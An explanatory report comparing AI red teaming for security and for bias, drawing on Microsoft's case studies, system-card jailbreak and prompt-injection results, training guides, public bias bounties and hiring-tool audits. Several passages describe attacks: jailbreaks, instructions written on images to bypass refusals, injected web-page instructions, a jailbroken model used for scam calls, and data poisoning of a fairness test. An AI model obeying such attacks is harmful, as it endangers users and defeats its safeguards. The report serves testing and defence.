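With n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. It excludes 50%, so the testers could be fairly confident that the generator favours men for this prompt.

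Whether the generator exaggerates reality depends on how many bosses are actually men. If the figure were 70% in the relevant country, the result would be compatible with a generator that simply matched the workforce. With 160 men in 200 pictures, the share would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%, which excludes 70%. The testers would have to decide which comparison matters, preferably before counting.

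They would also need the figures for secretaries, because the count of bosses alone can't show which of two problems the generator has. If 40 of 50 secretaries were also men, the generator would be underrepresenting women in offices generally, whereas if 40 were women, it would be assigning jobs by gender.

The interval covers only chance variation between pictures. It does not account for other prompts, selective reporting or labelling mistakes. Some figures will be seen from behind or have no obvious gender, and if five of the 40 "men" were really unclear, the share of clearly male bosses would be 70%.

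### Does the finding repeat?

Anyone who sends the same playlist to the same version of the application should get a similar reply, whereas the image generator produces a new picture each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, but that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it happened, or which other prompts would have a similar effect.

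That is true of the FFmpeg flaw but not of every attack on an AI system. In another of the five operations, the team tested a model that takes both pictures and text. It usually refused requests for illegal content typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. Like the gender result, these findings are rates. The relevant distinction here is between ordinary software and learned models, and some security problems, like bias, arise in learned models.

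Rare failures matter more in security testing than in testing for stereotypes. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and one success may be all the attacker needs. An image generator that produced a stereotyped picture 2% of the time would be a small problem for most of its users, so someone testing for stereotypes mainly needs to know what the generator typically does.

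Automation helps with both. Microsoft's team has built PyRIT, a free tool that can send large numbers of prompts and use another model to score the answers. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this scoring works well for simple tasks like spotting hate speech but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine.

### Judging severity and making repairs

The severity of the server flaw depends on what an intruder could reach and do. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this kind of assessment as straightforward, which seems a little optimistic. The same flaw would be serious on a server with access to customer records but almost harmless on an isolated one.

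Engineers would still agree on what they were assessing in the server flaw, but with gender bias they first need a policy on what counts as harm. The red team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harmful content, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements can be highly subjective. They also note that the risk depends on how a product is used, since a language model's mistakes are far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. Gender bias in an image generator would similarly do more harm in a school careers guide than on a birthday card.

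The video application's developers fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg to a secure version and moving it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation is useful even if someone later finds another flaw in FFmpeg, because a forged request couldn't reach those resources. The testers could check the fix by sending the malicious playlist again.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a fix for the image generator. Microsoft's red team only identifies problems, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. Anthropic has described two methods for addressing a related problem, political bias, in its Claude models. It adds instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and during training it rewards answers that fit a chosen set of character traits. Anthropic calls the system prompt instructions "not a foolproof method" because Claude may still give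 answers that don't follow them.

Telling an image generator to vary people's gender might likewise help only partly. Suppose that after the change, 28 of 50 bosses were men. That would be good evidence of an improvement, but the 95% interval for the share of men would run from 42% to 69%, so a fairly strong preference for men could remain. The instruction could also cause new mistakes, such as adding women to a picture of medieval bishops. Microsoft has used several rounds of testing and repair for language models. This seems sensible for bias too, since each repair needs a fresh measurement.

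### Adversarial and ordinary users

A model can produce harmful content for two kinds of user. An adversarial user gets round the model's safeguards, for instance by swapping characters in forbidden words or using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. An ordinary user asks for something innocent and gets harmful content anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the second case "probably worse", even if the content is identical. They add that most research on AI safety assumes an adversary and so overlooks the many ways systems fail by accident.

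They do not argue the point at length, but there are good reasons for it. Someone who defeats the safeguards wanted the harmful content and knows what it is, while an ordinary user may not notice a stereotype. There are also far more ordinary users. If 20,000 people a day asked the invented generator for a picture of a boss, it would produce about 6,000 more male bosses than an even split would. If a hundred people a day tricked it into drawing sexist cartoons, that would have much less effect on what most people see.

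The comparison holds only if the content is the same, and often it won't be. Adversarial users tend to look for much worse material, and some intend to use it against other people. In another operation, Microsoft's testers jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software to show how a scammer could automate fraudulent phone calls. Losing their savings to such a call would probably harm someone more than an accidental stereotype would.

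The two cases also call for different remedies. A safeguard that refuses hateful requests won't affect the prompt "a boss", because the request is harmless. Changing what the generator draws by default would help ordinary users but would not stop a determined one. Deliberate prompting can also make a model produce biased text that it seldom produces otherwise. Testers therefore need to record which kind of user they were imitating, because a failure rate measured with hostile prompts is a poor estimate of what ordinary users will get.

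Imitating an ordinary user can take as much care as imitating an attacker. In one operation, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. They are working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the chatbot's replies.

### Red teaming and benchmarks

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical about the whole practice. They examined six exercises, mostly run by AI companies, along with 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what AI red teaming covers, who should do it or what they should report. All six exercises found problems, but only three led to specific examples of harmful behaviour being published, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Some testers with little time kept returning to whatever kind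 of harm was easiest to produce. In their view, claims that red teaming can cure every risk "verge on security theater".

They want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what repairs followed and what other evaluations the model underwent. Microsoft's account of the gender test describes the method clearly enough for someone else to try it, but gives no target, result, resources used or repair. The account of the server flaw does include the repair. Both are short illustrations, and the company may well have fuller records, but an outsider cannot tell from the published account whether the image generator improved.

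Feffer and colleagues also separate risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from those that nearly everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaks of private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with the disputed risks and 19 only with the agreed ones. Feffer and colleagues think this puts too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts. Gender stereotypes are presumably a disputed risk and the server flaw an agreed one. But a harm can be serious even if people define it differently, and the better response is to settle on a definition before testing, which Feffer and colleagues also recommend.

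Microsoft's team does not present red teaming as a complete assessment. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast it with benchmarks, which make models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. Benchmarks measure only the harms their designers had in mind. Red teaming takes much more human effort but can uncover new harms and examine a product in the setting where people will use it. Red teamers' findings can then become the basis of a new benchmark. Other teams at Microsoft run the benchmarks.

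Feffer and colleagues provide some support for this division of labour. In all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They mainly criticise vague exercises and sparse reports, and Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves list how to standardise red teaming as an open question.

The gender test falls between red teaming and benchmarking. Its testers chose prompts to suit one product, as red teamers do, but repeated them and counted the results. If they ran the same prompts on five other generators and published the counts, they would have a small benchmark.

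### Bias and security tests in system cards

AI laboratories publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes a test of whether the model treats users differently based on their names. The user gives a name that is more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". Another model, GPT-4o, compares the answers and rates them for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with those of human raters.

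The test uses over 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as normal use, so it divides the score by ten and reports the result as an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a biased difference. This method is convenient but fairly rough, because the prompts target GPT-4o-mini's weak points. A newer model may have others, so a low score could partly reflect progress on old problems.

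Like Microsoft's gender test, this test imitates an ordinary user and looks for a difference across many answers, whereas the security tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) imitate attackers. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports how often the model refuses, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training, to check that GPT-6 Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. In a harder version, the attacker adapts over several turns, and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attempts.

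A model can look much more or less secure depending on how successful attacks are counted. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a different test with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but a company deciding whether to let Astra handle its email should probably pay more attention to the 8.5%, since an attacker can send more than one message.

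Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also keeps the two subjects apart, covering bias with the model's harmlessness and prompt injection with agent safety. The model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and did slightly worse on election integrity, though within the margin of error.

An Anthropic card from June 2026 lists a test of political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer it. The same card lists external red teaming and a live bug bounty under prompt injection. People paid to break a system will try things its makers did not think of, so they are more likely than a fixed set of questions about stereotypes to find a bias that appears only in an unusual setting.

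## Training testers: security guides, certificates and public exercises

Microsoft's red team sent each of its gender prompts 50 times, because one stereotyped image proves little. A tester trained in breaking into servers, where one success is enough, might not think to repeat a prompt. Security specialists can learn AI testing from certificates, free guides and group exercises, which differ widely in what they teach about bias. In this section, "bias" mostly means group bias.

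### Three certificates

CompTIA (2025), an American provider of IT certificates, published the objectives for its SecAI+ exam before the exam launched in February 2026. The exam is for people with a few years' experience in IT and about two in security. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, offers two AI certificates that are more advanced. *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* outlines the one for auditors, and *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* outlines the one for security managers.

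| Certificate | Where bias appears | Weight of that part of the exam | What candidates must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ | "Bias and fairness" as something to audit; "introducing biases" as an attack | 40% | Apply their knowledge to a scenario |
| SecAI+ | "Introduction of bias" as a risk; fairness as a principle of responsible AI | 19% | Explain |
| AI audit (AAIA) | Once, as an example of what to check in a model's input data | Not given | Evaluate |
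| AI security management (AAISM) | Not by name; the closest topic is "privacy, ethical, trust and safety controls" | 38% | Not specified for bias |

The percentages cover whole domains, and bias has a much smaller share. SecAI+ has at most 60 questions, so the 40% domain gets about 24. If CompTIA spread them evenly over the domain's six objectives, monitoring and auditing would get four. That objective has eight headings, and bias and fairness is one of four items under the last. A candidate could easily pass without seeing a question on bias.

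None of the three outlines includes a fairness measure. CompTIA describes its lists as examples and includes some practical questions, so an examiner could ask candidates to compare two groups' error rates. But a candidate could study every item in the objectives without learning how to calculate a statistical parity difference.

SecAI+ separates auditing for bias from analysing an attack that introduces it, but its list of 21 attacks includes hallucinations and overreliance, which usually happen without an attacker. The suggested countermeasures include prompt firewalls, encryption and rate limits. Data integrity controls might stop someone from poisoning a lender's records. None of the countermeasures would help if the records were genuine but contained few people from group B.

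ISACA's exam outline for auditors mentions bias only in connection with input data, although bias can also arise later, for example when a face recognition system uses a single threshold for everyone. Other tasks in the outline, such as evaluating an AI system's impact on people, could also cover these later sources. Learning Tree's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*, a commercial course, lists "Bias and Fairness" among the ethical considerations in its governance unit. ISACA covers testing techniques and sampling in the exam's other two domains, so students may have to work out for themselves that an accusation of bias needs a proper sample to support it.

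The omission from the security management outline may matter more, because people who hold that certificate are likely to decide what a security team tests. ISACA expects them to oversee a system's outputs for trust and safety, quality, explainability and robustness. Fairness is not on the list, though a manager could reasonably count it under ethics or trust.

### OWASP's guide to red teaming

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is free and gives much more practical detail. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The guide's list of key risks for newcomers puts prompt injection first and "bias and toxicity" second. It also warns that STRIDE, a common checklist for building threat models, leaves out many social harms, including bias.

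The guide is less clear about who the adversary is. OWASP tells testers to think like an attacker, but also to take the point of view of an affected user. It then widens the definition of an adversary to include the model itself. This lets a method designed around attackers cover bias, but it creates some confusion. A model that draws every nurse as a woman has no intent to cause a failure, and a team that treats it like an intruder may spend its time on access logs when it should be looking at the training data.

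The best advice in the OWASP guide is on dialect. A tester keeps the content of a request the same, changes only the language variety, for example from Standard American English to African American English, and compares the answers. OWASP cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which language models made markedly different job recommendations for speakers of different dialects without being told their race. A tester who only varied the stated race could miss this bias.

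In another of its examples, testers asked a car maker's Japanese chatbot about legal blood alcohol limits. When they asked in English, it gave the limits for English-speaking countries. A foreign driver in Japan could have broken the law by following the answer, with no attacker involved.

OWASP recognises that generative models give varying answers and asks for statistically rigorous tests. For prompt injection, it says that a single success may be enough to indicate a vulnerability. There is no equivalent rule for bias, and counting bad answers would not be enough, because the tester also needs to know how the model treats a comparison group.

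An appendix lists four fairness measures, but OWASP leaves thresholds and interpretation to future guidance. Applied to the invented lender, which approved 55% of group A and 40% of group B, the measures would give these results:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Approval rates | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 |
| Disparate impact | Approval rates, as a ratio | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 |
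| Equal opportunity difference | Approval rates among qualified people | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Average absolute odds difference | The gaps in true and false positive rates, averaged | (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15 |

OWASP defines equal opportunity wrongly, or at least very loosely, as giving the same proportion of each population the favourable outcome, which is statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues compare only the qualified members of each group. By their measure, a lender that approves exactly the people who will repay has an equal opportunity difference of zero, but a tester who followed OWASP's wording would report the gap in approval rates.

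All four measures also need a clear favourable outcome, such as getting a loan, so they are hard to apply to a chatbot that writes stories or gives careers advice. For such chatbots, OWASP suggests looking at stereotypes, how well the model works in different languages and how it handles political topics (which is closer to political bias), but it gives no formulas.

The guide's checklists include tests for demographic bias, stereotypes and discriminatory answers in the phase for testing a model on its own, but not in the phase for testing the finished application. A recruiter's system prompt or document collection could introduce a bias that the base model did not have, and a team that only followed the checklists would probably miss it.

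OWASP released its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025. The guide lists bias and fairness failures alongside adversarial manipulation and poisoned data, and has separate tests for biased content, dataset diversity and poisoned training sets. Keeping these tests separate is sensible because a tester can report that a group is missing from the data without alleging sabotage.

In 2026 OWASP followed its red-teaming guide with a manual. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists bias among the aims of the project that produced the manual. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases from planning to repair, and metrics such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. This rate is a poor measure of group bias because it can hide differences between groups. Suppose a chatbot discourages 10% of the women and 2% of the men who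 ask about becoming engineers. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall rate is 6%, the same as if the chatbot discouraged 6% of each group.

### UNESCO's playbook for non-specialists

UNESCO's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) starts from the harm and requires no background in security. The United Nations agency wrote the playbook after exercises with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. According to The Living Library's summary of the same title, the playbook is meant to expose stereotypes, bias and other harms, and uses examples from technology-facilitated gender-based violence (abuse committed with digital tools, such as online harassment).

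The playbook takes organisers from planning to follow-up. For a school that wanted to know whether an AI tutor discourages girls from studying physics, the steps might be:

1. **Choose a narrow question and the people to answer it.** The school recruits teachers and pupils, who know what discouragement sounds like, and someone who can analyse the results.
2. **Write the challenge.** Participants describe a pupil who has done badly in a physics test and ask what the pupil should do next. Each request has two versions, identical except for the pupil's gender.
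3. **Run it.** Participants send both versions several times and save every answer, including the dull ones.
4. **Check the answers.** Reviewers score how encouraging each answer is and how hard the suggested exercises are, ideally without knowing which version they are reading.
5. **Pass on the results.** The school sends the prompts, answers and scores to the tutor's developer, and repeats the test after any change.

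In this exercise, participants behave like ordinary users and look for unintended harm. UNESCO also covers testing for malicious use, where participants imitate someone who wants to do harm. They might try to get a model to write threats against a woman journalist and then reword them so they appear to come from dozens of people.

The two exercises need different evidence. The tutor test requires a comparison with answers given to boys, since the tutor might discourage everyone. The harassment test needs no comparison, because a usable threat is dangerous even if the model would also write one about a man. Participants also need different briefings. Telling people to "break" the tutor would encourage them to write prompts that no pupil would send.

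Non-specialists may well be better than security staff at the second step. A physics teacher has probably heard dozens of ways of telling a girl that the subject is not for her, while an engineer might think only of the crude ones. The fourth step is harder for non-specialists, because a few striking answers can easily persuade a group that it has found a pattern.

An exercise doesn't need a working system. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) discusses a tabletop exercise on AI in schools. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented scenario. This can suggest who might be harmed and who would have to respond, but it cannot produce a failure rate because no system is tested.

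### Public exercises since 2021

Twitter ran an early bias bounty in 2021, in connection with the DEF CON hacker convention. It published the code of a model it had used to crop photos and offered prizes for evidence of harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated and altered artificial faces and found that the model favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants reported that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic. Because entrants had the model, they could run it as often as they liked and show a pattern instead of a single bad crop.

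The US Defense Department announced a bias bounty for language models in January 2024 and ran it through Bugcrowd, a company that manages rewards for finding security flaws. Twitter had launched an AI bias bounty more than two years earlier, although securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a blog post about the Defense Department's programme, calls that programme the first.

DEF CON hosted a much larger event in August 2023. Over 2,200 people tested eight language models in 50-minute sessions, choosing from 21 challenges that ranged from security to misinformation and discrimination. They held more than 17,000 conversations, an average of seven or eight each. The organisers later reported that some successful methods, such as asking for a story or claiming to be an expert, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A sincere user who does the same could get the same bad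 answer, so a failure found by someone acting as an attacker sometimes matters for ordinary users too.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence organised a challenge on cultural bias in late 2024 and reported on it in 2025. Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, met in Singapore, and more than 300 other people took part online. They tested four models in English and in regional languages, and found stereotypes in both, including ones about gender and ethnicity. English-only tests would have missed much of this. The number of successful prompts in each language is a weaker guide to where the models are more biased, because it also depends on how many prompts people tried and how good they were at writing them.

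The Defense Department's medical exercise, also reported in 2025, had more than 200 participants, mainly clinicians and health analysts. They compared three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical chatbot, and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. That is about four per person, which suggests that medical staff can find plenty of problems without being security experts. But the total combines security flaws with biases, and nobody can estimate how often a patient would encounter either without knowing the number of attempts.

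### Should security testers learn both?

There is a good practical case for teaching security and bias testing together. OWASP tells testers to agree on the scope, record each test and its evidence, recommend a repair and test again afterwards, and these steps also work for bias. A developer can do little with a complaint that a chatbot is sexist if it leaves out the prompts, the model version and the number of attempts. Security testers already know how to write reports that let someone else reproduce the result.

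Timing is another reason to train security testers. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that red teaming can achieve more while a system is in development than after it is finished, according to *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which helped fund the research. OWASP also recommends starting security testing early. A security tester who is involved at that stage and knows what group bias looks like could ask about missing groups before the developers have trained anything.

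The habits of security work can also hinder testing for bias, starting with how tests are scoped. In an ordinary security test, the client decides what testers may examine, but bias mostly harms people other than the client. Singh and colleagues ask whose interests red teaming protects and who defines problematic behaviour. OWASP wants the rules for each test to address "protected classes and sensitive topics", but doesn't say what those rules should be. A nervous client could use them to put race off limits, and a tester who had learned never to exceed the agreed scope would comply.

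OWASP's list of seven essential skills for a red team omits statistics, even though its guide calls for statistically rigorous tests. Social science and ethics share one entry. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* comes closer to what testers need because it includes two kinds of test for bias in decisions. Parity tests compare how often different groups get a good result, and perturbation tests change one detail of a case, such as a name, to check whether the decision changes.

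Suppose a tester submits 100 pairs of CVs to a hiring tool, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 85 pairs the tool treats both alike, in 12 it accepts only the man and in 3 only the woman. The correct comparison is 12 against 3, but someone used to collecting exploits might report the 12 as discrimination and leave out the 3. If the tool had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of bias, provided gender was the only trait the tester tested.

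Social knowledge is harder to teach in a short course. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of people who build and use red-teaming datasets, concludes that their way of thinking about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. The same answer can affect two people differently. For example, advice to "just call the police" may be adequate for one victim of domestic violence but dangerous for another whose right to stay in the country depends on her husband.

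*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends teams with several kinds of expertise, because many failures come from how models, users and their surroundings interact. OWASP also accepts that different experts may handle bias and technical attacks. Dividing the work this way seems more realistic than training every security tester in social science. It would still be worthwhile to teach both groups together about scope, records and repetition, provided that security testers also learn enough about sampling to recognise when they need a statistician, and bias specialists learn enough about data poisoning to know when to ask for the edit logs.

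### What does the training achieve?

The certificates, guides and exercises described here offer little evidence on whether training makes people better at finding bias. The SecAI+ score, with a pass mark of 600 on a scale from 100 to 900, measures how well candidates answer exam questions. Public exercises count the problems that participants report but do not compare trained participants with untrained ones. Singh and colleagues also see these events as a way for people to learn about the limits of AI tools, which is worthwhile but a different aim from producing competent testers.

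Researchers could test a course with a fairly simple trial. They could randomly assign half of a group of security testers to take it, then have everyone examine several chatbots, some with a planted disparity and some without. They would need to count false alarms as well as correct detections, since a course that merely taught people to suspect bias everywhere would increase both.

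## Auditing hiring tools for discrimination

In this section, bias means group bias. Auditors of American hiring tools have an agreed limit to compare their results with, because federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb for comparing the rates at which employers select different groups. People who test chatbots for stereotypes rarely have such a limit.

Two research teams have applied that rule to pymetrics, a start-up that screened job applicants for large employers. In 2020, a university team checked the company's source code and passed it. In 2026, another team analysed about 4.2 million real applications and found adverse impact on Black applicants in roughly one position in ten. Both results can be correct because the teams tested different things.

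### The four-fifths rule

The rule uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer selects 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

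The impact ratio, like the statistical parity difference, does not account for who was qualified. A low ratio can prompt an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. A case may also depend on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need.

A ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, especially when few people apply. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a result as adverse impact only if it also passes a test of statistical significance:

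z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is that of the other group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The result is significant if z is at least 1.96. If two groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap that large in either direction would appear about 5% of the time.

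If an employer selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.70. The overall selection rate, p, is 570/1,200, or 0.475, and z is about 3.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. With 10 of 20 White applicants and 7 of 20 Black applicants selected, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be only about 1.0.

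The rule's standing in federal law is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put the whole theory of disparate impact under scrutiny. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing it contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. New York City's own rule still requires auditors to calculate the impact ratio.

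### The 2020 audit of the source code

Applicants to a pymetrics client played at least twelve short online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like the client's best current employees, usually a group of 50 to 100 people. It then tested the model on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and gender. If the lowest impact ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics looked for a fairer combination of game results, and it released no model if it couldn't find one.

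Researchers at Northeastern University checked whether the software did this. Because pymetrics paid for the audit, the auditors' independence was a concern. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how they addressed it. The company paid the university through a grant, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They could publish bad results if they first gave the company 30 days to fix the problem.

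Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although Wilson and colleagues write that the company's staff did not alter the methods or results. The university team also wrote its own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), but removed the section on model training at the company's request.

The auditors asked five questions:

| Question | Finding |
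|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender as an input? | No, only the test afterwards does |
| Can manipulated training data get a biased model past the test? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software would not prevent it, but a manual review makes it harder |
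| Does the way the company prepares its data distort the test? | Not enough to matter |

For the third question, Wilson and colleagues imagined a data poisoning attack in which a malicious client tried to get pymetrics to unknowingly approve a biased model. The client could change the data about its own employees in any way it liked. It might supply data only from people in one demographic group, or have a single employee play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 imaginary people.

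The attacks failed because every path through the code ended at the fairness test. Either the software could not find a model that passed, or it corrected for the bad data and produced one that did. The client also did not control the bias group, so it could not poison the test data. However, a client that pushed the ratio down to 0.81 would still pass the test.

On the fourth question, the auditors found that a data scientist at pymetrics could skip the test and upload a model, because the production system did not repeat the test. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, so deliberately releasing an untested model would require two people to collude. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable, though it would still have been sensible to rerun the test automatically at upload.

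The fifth question mainly concerned players who skipped part of a game. The company filled each gap in the data with the median value for all players, but some groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps and got similar impact ratios. The model they examined passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so a client that planned to interview only the top few per cent could not rely on this result.

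The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games predict how well someone does a job. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use, and this omission turned out to be the most important.

### Four million applications, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The agreement gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. The models recommended 58% of applications on average. The researchers treat the rest as rejections, since few employers could read the 2,404 applications a typical position attracted.

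The audit first pooled all the applications, and every group passed the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had found earlier. It then tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race. The last two columns give the share of positions with adverse impact on each group.

| Group | Selection rate, pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
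|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

With hundreds of positions, some large gaps will arise by chance, as with CrowdStrike's many wordings. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sets a stricter standard for significance so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. After the correction, about 82 positions still show adverse impact on Black applicants, of which about four at most should be false alarms. An agency deciding which employers to investigate might reasonably start from the longer, uncorrected list.

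Pooling can hide a disparity because a fair position dilutes an unfair one. Suppose the employer with position X also has a position Y, for which it selects half of each group:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position X | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| Position Y | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 |
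| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 0.94 | 1.5 |

The pooled figures pass both tests. But if the employer had selected Black and White applicants for X at the same rate, by raising the Black rate to match, it would have selected 30 more Black applicants. The good result for Y does not help those 30 people.

Pooling can also make a fair employer appear to discriminate. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants from every group for one job and 20% for another. Of 1,000 White applicants, 800 apply for the first job and 200 for the second, while the 1,000 Black applicants split the opposite way. The pooled rates are then 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54, even though each job has the same acceptance rate for both groups. Testing each position separately avoids both mistakes, and the federal guidelines already call for it, but positions with few applicants give noisy results or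 drop out of the analysis altogether.

Black people submitted 39,986 applications, 26% of their total, to the positions with adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have gone forward. The equivalent number for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because far more of them applied.

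Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. In 2020 pymetrics told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The two figures may be compatible, since employers decide whether the company can collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the problem because the analysis excludes positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the true ratio for any single position could be higher or lower than measured, depending on who chose not to answer.

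Pymetrics tested every model for adverse impact, yet Bommasani and colleagues later found a lot of it. The difference may come from who was tested. The 2020 audit by Wilson and colleagues confirmed that models passed on the bias group, a reference group of earlier players around the world, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at people who actually applied. Applicants for a warehouse job in one city may play the games quite differently from that group. Wilson and colleagues saw this risk but could not directly check whether the bias group was representative. They took some comfort from the company's promise to retest models on real applicants and withdraw any that failed, but that retesting was outside the audit. The two studies also used different cut-offs, and the 2020 findings don't extend to models that pymetrics built at other times, so the later results don't prove that the company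 misled anyone.

Bommasani and colleagues found another harm that the impact ratio does not measure. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. By contrast, rejections looked independent when they reanalysed an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. When many employers buy from one vendor, the same person can be rejected by all of them for the same reason. A poisoned model would also affect more than one employer, because some pymetrics clients shared a single model.

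### What New York City's audits contain

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* requires an audit to include at least a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category. The categories cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

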